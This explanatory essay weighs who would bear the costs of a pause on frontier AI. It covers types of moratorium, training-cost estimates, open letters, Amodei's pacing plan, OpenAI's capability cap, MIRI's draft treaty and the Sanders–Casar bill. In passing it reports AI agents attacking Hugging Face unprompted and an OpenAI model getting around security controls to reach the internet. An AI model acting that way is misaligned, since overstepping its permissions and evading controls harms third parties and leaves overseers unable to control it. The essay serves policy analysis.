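# Who would bear the costs of a moratorium on advanced AI development

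## What is a moratorium on advanced AI, and what kinds of cost can it create?

A moratorium on advanced AI, or pause, is a temporary halt to a defined activity in developing the most capable AI systems. The activity is usually training, but sometimes it is public release or the production of the chips that AI runs on. A government could impose a moratorium by law, several governments could agree on one by treaty, or a company could adopt one voluntarily. Researchers and campaigners have called for pauses since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to argue for a slowdown instead. These proposals would restrict different activities, so their costs would fall on different people.

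Most people who want a pause fear loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them and nobody can stop them. They also fear misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help design a pathogen. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, adds war between rival states and the concentration of power in a few hands. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas.

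That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the damage was minimal but argues that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He reports similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, yet he wants slower progress rather than a pause.

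### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It is built on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model by running billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is difficult to use.

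Developers refine the base model through further training, called post-training, in which they train it on selected examples and reward good outputs. This takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful requests, and deploy it. They may sell access to the public or use the model inside the company, where outsiders see little of it. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run or modify them.

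A rule that stops one of these stages may allow the others to continue. For years, most progress came from bigger pre-training runs. Lately, more of it has come from post-training and from giving models more time to compute before they answer, so a halt to pre-training alone would block a smaller share of progress than it would have a few years ago.

The usual yardstick for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A run's total FLOP show how much calculation went into it, and with a few assumptions they convert into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

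$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The denominator is the number of operations that one chip actually completes in an hour, which is below its peak because chips never run at full speed for long. At 25% utilisation, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on chips with a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take about 47 days. Denain and Wu use pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which give a range of about $120 million to $560 million. These figures are therefore useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

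They match what others report. Estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that training costs had grown by a factor of two to three a year for eight years and projected runs of over a billion dollars by 2027.

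The final training run, however, is a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, with under 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, a limit on the size of training runs would leave most of the other spending legal, though rather less worthwhile.

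Few organisations can afford training runs of this size, and a university department has none to give up. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI*, a tracker by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in the field. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX. Even the largest labs cannot pay for their plans out of profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

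### Five things that people call a pause

*Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 written debate on pausing AI among forecasters and campaigners. They all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, a participant, concluded that many opponents were against something other than what supporters had in mind. People use the word for at least five different measures.

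The classic version is **a halt to training above a limit**. Lawmakers set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP that no training run may exceed, and smaller runs continue. In the 2023 debate, a typical suggestion was to forbid training anything bigger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to defining such a limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, so a fixed limit gets weaker every year. Chips also keep improving and accumulating during the halt. Some participants in the debate feared a "compute overhang", a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends and everyone uses the accumulated hardware at once.

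**A ban on a type of system** sets a capability threshold, which applies to any system that can do certain things, regardless of its size or maker. Two of the plans that Barnett and colleagues review would prevent superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most domains), one of them for two decades. In principle, such a ban would apply equally to a three-person start-up and Google. Enforcing it requires measuring whether a system has the banned capability, and Barnett and colleagues think that defining such measures still needs significant work. In practice, both plans also rely on limits to computing power.

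**A freeze on chips or data centres** stops new ones from being built but lets everyone keep using those that already exist. Barnett and colleagues sketch a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They consider it feasible because production is concentrated in dozens of costly and fragile factories, and because rival states could easily check that no new cutting-edge chips were being made. Either freeze would limit the compute overhang, but it would also affect buyers who want the same hardware and have nothing to do with frontier models.

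**A voluntary delay by one company** needs no law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November 2026 until at least January 2027. Amodei, its CEO, stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wants time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) notes that smaller research continues during the delay, and that the company may extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

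**Pacing** means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei's aim is for companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. These definitions can conflict, because a company could follow every procedure Amodei wants and still reach that level early. Under the second definition, a government that delayed the arrival date by ten years would in effect have imposed a pause.

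Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the legislation he proposes could slow development and sometimes stop it. After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait. They could also block the training of models with inadequate safeguards. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. Other proposals use a company threshold, which selects developers by revenue or spending rather than the size of any one model.

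The costs of a moratorium depend as much on its duration as on its type. Participants in the 2023 debate discussed a six-month pause, a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator is in place, and an indefinite stop. A rule that delays one of a company's product launches if it lasts six weeks could put the same company out of business if it lasts twenty years.

### What a pause can cost

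The most obvious burden of a moratorium is the prohibition itself, which falls only on those who wanted to do the banned work and could have done it. If the law forbids training runs that cost $500 million, a laboratory with a budget of $5 million loses none of its own projects, although it may have to go without models that others would have built.

Developers that are allowed to continue must often pay to comply. They write risk assessments, submit to tests and audits, and hire people to deal with the regulator. Much of this expense is no lower for a small company than for a large one. A firm that spends $10 billion a quarter can easily absorb the cost of a report that takes ten staff a year to produce, but the same report could put a firm with thirty employees out of business.

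Monitoring is itself a burden, since those inspected can lose secrecy and freedom as well as money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that they have not fully delivered it, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect and the process is "expensive and annoying". Monitoring can also affect people who never train a large model. Barnett and colleagues list measures that include tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, watching what they do on their computers, and limiting sales of gaming chips. They do not think every plan needs these measures, and they hope to exempt home computers from one of their own plans. But inspectors would have to search more widely if dangerous AI required only weaker hardware.

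A moratorium can also change companies' market positions. A company that stops while others continue may lose customers and staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this cost, Lotz writes. Astral Codex Ten argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would penalize them in particular. A pause can also help companies that have already trained strong models. If the new rule exempts existing models, an arrangement lawyers call grandfathering, these companies can keep selling theirs while would-be challengers wait.

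The last burden is the delay of benefits, which can fall on people who have never heard of the moratorium. If a pause postpones a medical treatment by two years, some patients will die before it arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The size of this burden would depend on what AI would have delivered and on the harm that a pause would prevent over the same period.

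Adding these burdens together does not give the total loss to society, because some of them are offset by gains elsewhere. When one company loses a customer to another, the loss and the gain roughly cancel out. But if a pause delays a treatment until it is too late for a patient, no one else gains what the patient lost. An estimate of the industry's losses from a pause can therefore be a poor guide to everyone else's, and vice versa.

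### Where a cost finally lands

Economists use the word "incidence" to mean who ends up bearing a cost, which can differ from who is legally required to pay it. Suppose a government levies a tax of €1 on every bottle of wine and requires shops to pay it. If the shops raise the price of a €10 bottle to €10.60, buyers bear 60 cents of the tax and the shops, which keep €9.60 a bottle, bear the other 40 cents.

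The split depends on who can more easily walk away. For a small tax in a competitive market, the buyers' share is roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ measures how sharply sellers cut the quantity they offer when they receive less, and $\varepsilon_d$ how sharply buyers cut back when they must pay more. With values of 1.5 and 1, buyers carry 60%. If they could easily switch to beer, $\varepsilon_d$ would be larger and the shops would have to swallow more of the tax.

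The same reasoning applies to a pause, though there is no simple formula for it. An AI company that must pay for outside evaluators can raise its prices only if its customers have no better alternative. Customers will probably pay much of the cost if every competitor has the same duty, but the company and its investors will bear more of it if a foreign competitor is exempt. Chip makers may lose orders under a training halt even if the rules don't apply to them, and researchers who rent access to the newest models may have to use older ones.

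## How do calls for a pause say who should stop?

Open letters are not binding, but their wording can shape later laws. In most calls for a pause, the signatories indicate who should stop in two ways. They appeal to a group, such as "labs" or "society", and they describe an activity to stop, which affects only people who could have carried it out. The group they appeal to is seldom the same as the group that would be affected.

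### "All AI labs" in 2023

The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

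Thousands of university groups, start-ups and corporate departments could call themselves AI labs, but hardly any had the money or chips to build a more powerful model than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. In practice, the signatories were asking a handful of companies to stop. They more or less acknowledged this when they wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general, only the race towards ever-larger models.

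It was harder to tell exactly which companies would have to stop. OpenAI had not revealed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, and "powerful" could refer to either the size of the training run or the resulting model's abilities. The limit would also have affected OpenAI and its rivals differently, although the letter addressed them in the same words. A rival could have trained a model up to GPT-4's level but no further, while OpenAI continued to sell GPT-4.

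The same sentence would also apply to more developers over time. By 2026, companies well behind the frontier were releasing models stronger than GPT-4. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, but a permanent ban with the same wording would by now restrict many developers the signatories probably did not have in mind.

Amodei thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, the companies would have borne the costs of a delay that improved safety very little. But the signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Amodei now proposes something fairly similar.

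Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues raised a different objection. The letter's first footnote cites their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised ever-larger language models. In a reply published within days of the letter, the four agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed these harms on companies' pursuit of profit, and they wanted the companies that build and deploy AI systems to answer for what those systems produce.

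A halt to training would have done little about any of this. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and the people who labelled its data would have earned the same wages. The policy in the reply would instead place the burden on products already in use, and could affect many more organisations than the pause would have. For example, a firm that screens job applicants with a small, cheap model can treat them unfairly even though its model could not outperform GPT-4.

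### A ban with no addressee

The Future of Life Institute's next major call, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A preamble mentions that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but the demand itself names no company, laboratory or government. It also does not specify who would impose the ban or decide when scientists agree.

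Read literally, the ban applies to everyone, including armies and hobbyists. It would not have shut down any existing system in 2025, since no one had built superintelligence. The burden it imposes depends on how early "development" begins. If the word covers only the training run that would produce superintelligence, a few companies would each lose one project. If it also covers the research that makes such a run possible, an academic who discovers a more efficient training method could be breaking the law without owning any advanced chips. Anyone who drafts legislation, such as the Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress, has to decide where development begins.

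The two calls also differ in who must act for the restriction to end. The 2023 pause would have lapsed after six months unless someone extended it, so those who wanted more time would have had to persuade others. The 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until its conditions are met, so those who want to build superintelligence would have to persuade scientists and the public. A large company can pay for years of safety research and publicity to do this, but a small one probably can't.

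### Amodei's turn from stopping to slowing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei linked to it in his essay of 12 September and adopted the phrase for his own plan. The word "pacing" appeals to people who dislike pauses. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it to how well society can cope. But he also thinks no one knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

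Amodei's September plan has three steps, each needing wider cooperation than the last. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

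A university laboratory would not have to slow down under any of these steps. But Amodei spreads responsibility beyond OpenAI. He writes that every frontier company should behave as if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had happened to it. Milder incidents at other companies give him a reason for this, but a company with a clean record would take on the same duties as OpenAI.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turns to legislation. Mynavi News and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe his five principles in detail:

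1. Risk assessment: companies would assess a frontier model's risks before they train it and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency or a licensed third party would examine models, mainly for threats in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and dangers to national security. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
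3. Embedded evaluators: independent experts would work inside the company to check whether it follows its safety rules, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. Speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds its own, better successors: the waiting period of 60 to 90 days belongs here.
5. Pacing the frontier: the law would deliberately restrain the development of the most powerful models.

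The fifth principle could take two forms. Congress could limit the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would leave the exact levels to a regulator.

A limit on computing power would take the most from the companies with the most chips, however careful they are. It would also give companies a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research, since only capabilities research would count toward the limit. The capability rule would stop only careless companies, at least if the regulator can tell which ones are careless. It would therefore be harder on a company that can build a strong model but can't afford to secure it.

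Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which complicates the choice. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level 10, and only two companies can reach that level this year. Three years later, the leaders are at level 20, and a start-up with fifty employees reaches level 10. If "frontier" means close to the leaders, the law doesn't cover the start-up, although its model is as dangerous as those the law first covered. If the law fixes the level at 10, the start-up must meet standards written for much larger companies. Eventually, the law can't both spare small developers and stop every dangerous model.

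The waiting period is meant to give people time to examine a new model before it starts work on the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, but he expects this could change in the near future. The article also cites findings by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. During the wait, a company could still use the new model for safety and security work, under what UA.News calls narrow exceptions. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

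*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a waiting period. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using their current best model during the wait, and it is only slightly behind the new one.

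In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the 60-day case, each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, delaying progress by one year would require waiting roughly 174 days after every new frontier model, almost three times the minimum he proposes. The wait would probably need to be even longer, because the rate was higher, at about 2.6, for the shorter wait. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up research, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But if the general picture is right, the waiting period places little burden on companies mainly because it does not slow them down much.

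People who want a full stop find this exasperating. In an earlier post, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, when the only safe thing to do was to stop the car. After reading the second essay, Häggström decided that 50 had been too generous and 85 would have been more accurate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

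### OpenAI's adjustable cap

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods become more trustworthy and human capabilities grow. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

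The two executives argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. On this view, a company could solve alignment and still have to wait. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their pledge that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They ask other leading developers to promise the same.

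A cap needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's preferred one is perplexity, which it would combine with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Split a passage into $N$ pieces, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came at position $i$. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

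OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay eight days earlier, but he concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A cap based mainly on perplexity would therefore fall mainly on companies that improve their models through pre-training, while a rival that made the same gains by teaching its models to reason for longer might stay under it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them with internal code.

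Altman and Brockman give no number for the cap. They also do not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules, which UA.News regards as the main difference from Amodei's proposal. They want common standards so that cautious companies do not lose ground to reckless ones. But without an enforcer, the standards would bind only the companies that agreed to them, and a company that refused to sign would lose nothing.

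### Who "we" are

Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Only a few companies improve frontier models, so the second "we" has to mean them. Altman's "we" includes everyone who will have to live with the result. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, he writes that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

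There is a good argument for involving everyone. If superintelligence could change or end every human life, a few executives should not decide about it alone, and the 2023 letter had already warned against leaving such choices to unelected technology leaders. But a right to decide does little for people who cannot see what a company is training or tell it to stop. Suppose a vague public debate produces a cap that society is said to have chosen, a company builds up to it, and the cap turns out to be too high. The company could say that it stayed within society's limit. The public would share the blame for a training run that perhaps two hundred people had worked on, and it would suffer most of the damage.

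"Stochastic Parrots" assigns responsibility to the companies that make and sell AI systems, which makes it easy to identify who should be restrained. It is less clear who would bear the costs, since a company that must answer for its products may raise prices or drop customers it finds too risky. This approach also does little about systems that nobody has released yet, the kind that worry Amodei and Altman the most.

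The heads of the companies tend to describe the matter as a coordination problem. Each company would like everyone to slow down but fears slowing down alone. A simple game with made-up payoffs illustrates this. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's:

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

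A gets one more point by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. An enforceable rule that made them slow down would leave both better off.

This fear is reasonable because the gaps between companies are small. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". But the table includes only two players. It leaves out customers who would wait longer for a better model, smaller rivals that would have to follow the same rule, and people whom a reckless model might harm. If two companies get 3 points each by agreeing to slow down, the rest of the world could be much better or much worse off.

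At the international level, the actors are states. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by American companies while China continues, and would like him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The question is fair because Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would also count against a worldwide pause. If those reasons are enough on their own, he would oppose a pause even if China joined it.

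Donald Trump goes further and presents restraint as the danger. UA.News writes that he was sceptical of the September calls to slow down. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". On this view, a slowdown harms the whole nation, so a company that wants one is asking its fellow citizens to fall behind. Trump did back the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But the accord is voluntary, so companies choose how much to spend on safety, and the public bears the remaining risk.

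Chinese officials complain of Cold War tactics, and Amodei's plan shows why they might object. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. He also promises that the United States need not lose its lead by coordinating the pace of development. An American company can take this as reassurance that slowing down will not ruin it, but to a Chinese company it means slowing down too, with fewer chips, and remaining behind.

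## Whom would the written proposals actually restrict?

A moratorium law, unlike an open letter, needs a limit that inspectors can check and courts can enforce, so its drafters must choose something to measure. Because they measure different things, two texts from 2025 and 2026 would treat the same $3 million training run differently. One would ban it. The other would allow it unless the finished model turned out to have one of six forbidden traits, in which case its makers could go to prison.

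### Four things a law can measure

Compute is the easiest to put into numbers. For most language models, the FLOP in a training run come to roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, which makes six. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for them $N$ counts only the part in use.

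At the prices used earlier (25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour), four examples look like this:

- 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens take $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and cost about $1,300, which a determined student could pay.
- 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens take $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and cost about $190,000. This is within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university group.
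- 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens take $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and cost about $14 million. Meta trained a model of about this size in 2024.
- 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible frontier run, take $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and cost about $670 million.

The largest training run is 500,000 times the size of the smallest, so a compute threshold can restrict almost every developer or almost none, depending on where it is set. A threshold can also miss capable models, because the formula for measuring compute covers pre-training but leaves out much of the later work that now drives progress. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

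Modified models are another difficulty. Three people could download the 70-billion-parameter model and train it further with $10^{21}$ FLOP for about $2,200. That run is tiny if the law counts only their own training, but if it counts all the compute that went into the model, the total is above $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and they could break the law without ever having owned an advanced chip.

A company threshold avoids this problem, since three people with no revenue are exempt whatever they do. But revenue is a poor guide to what a developer is training. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell, so a revenue test would have missed it. The same test would cover a supermarket chain with a small model for predicting milk sales. Legislators can exempt the supermarket by adding a compute threshold,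 and cover the start-up by counting spending as well as revenue.

Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if it took little compute to train. But they are harder to comply with. Developers can count FLOP in advance and stop in time, but they often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they can't be sure beforehand that it will stay below a capability threshold. They also need experts to test for the forbidden abilities, and a company with ten employees may have none.

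The last option is to restrict hardware, which Sanders had already tried in March 2026 with the US Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). It would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A challenger without data centres of its own would have to rent from its competitors. Limits on hardware are easier to enforce than limits on software because buildings and chips are hard to hide.

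### The MIRI draft: a low limit for everyone

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty combines compute and hardware limits. They want to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, but the limits would apply to developers everywhere.

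The draft would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. At the same prices as before, a run would cost about $2.2 million at the upper threshold and about $22,000 at the lower one. The frontier run and the 70-billion-parameter run would both be illegal, the 7-billion-parameter run would need approval, and the student could continue as before.

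These limits are low for a treaty against superintelligence, as no one believes that a $3 million training run would produce one today. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for setting them so low. First, nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could lead to human extinction, whereas one that is too low would only deprive people of useful models. Second, many near-leading models were only slightly above the limit. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Third, algorithms will probably improve before a treaty takes effect, so a model trained at the limit then would be better than one trained at the limit today.

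The first reason matters most. If extinction is even a modest possibility, it makes sense to restrict some harmless runs. But those restrictions fall on people who had no plan to build superintelligence. A company that wants a good translation model for $5 million would have to give it up because no one can be certain where the danger starts. Someone who thinks today's methods are far from dangerous will find this unacceptable, and debating the right number of FLOP won't change their mind.

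The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Newer chips count for more, so 16 H100-equivalents could be six or seven chips of a later generation. At 25% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations an hour. They would reach the two training thresholds after

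$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.4 \times 10^{19}} \approx 700 \text{ hours} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{24}}{1.4 \times 10^{19}} \approx 70{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

which is about 29 days and eight years. Someone who obeys the chip limit would thus need extraordinary patience to break the ban on large runs, although several owners could pool their chips. The limit does much less to enforce the permit rule, since a small group could train in its own office for two months and never ask anyone.

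Many organisations own more than 16 such chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A pharmaceutical company may use them to simulate molecules, and an investment fund to forecast prices. Under the draft, these owners would have to put their chips in a monitored facility and let inspectors determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, but hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for inspections. Anyone who rents computing power from a cloud provider would avoid the inspections but would probably still pay a share of their cost.

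People could still legally use existing models, even those trained with far more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, so someone content with today's chatbots would lose little. The draft also restricts some research on algorithms, because better algorithms would undermine the compute limit.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, would mean giving up some useful AI, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign it. But they are unusually precise about what they want to prohibit, so almost any developer could work out in a few minutes which of its planned training runs would be illegal.

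### The Sanders–Casar bill: a high limit and a long list

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They had not yet released the full text when they announced it, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill contains a temporary pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a ban on systems with certain warning signs, and each part uses a different criterion.

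The pause covers "advanced" AI systems, which the summary that accompanies the bill defines as those trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, and a run of that size costs about $22 million. Only the last of the four example runs would have to stop, and a developer could still train another DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. If this were the whole bill, many smaller rivals could use the pause to catch up.

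The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, whether it opposed AI or just opposed creating new departments. Companies would still face restrictions after the pause. Stan writes that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before they develop a system and obtain final approval before they release it to the public.

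The wording of the permanent ban changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan describes the bill's own definition similarly, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

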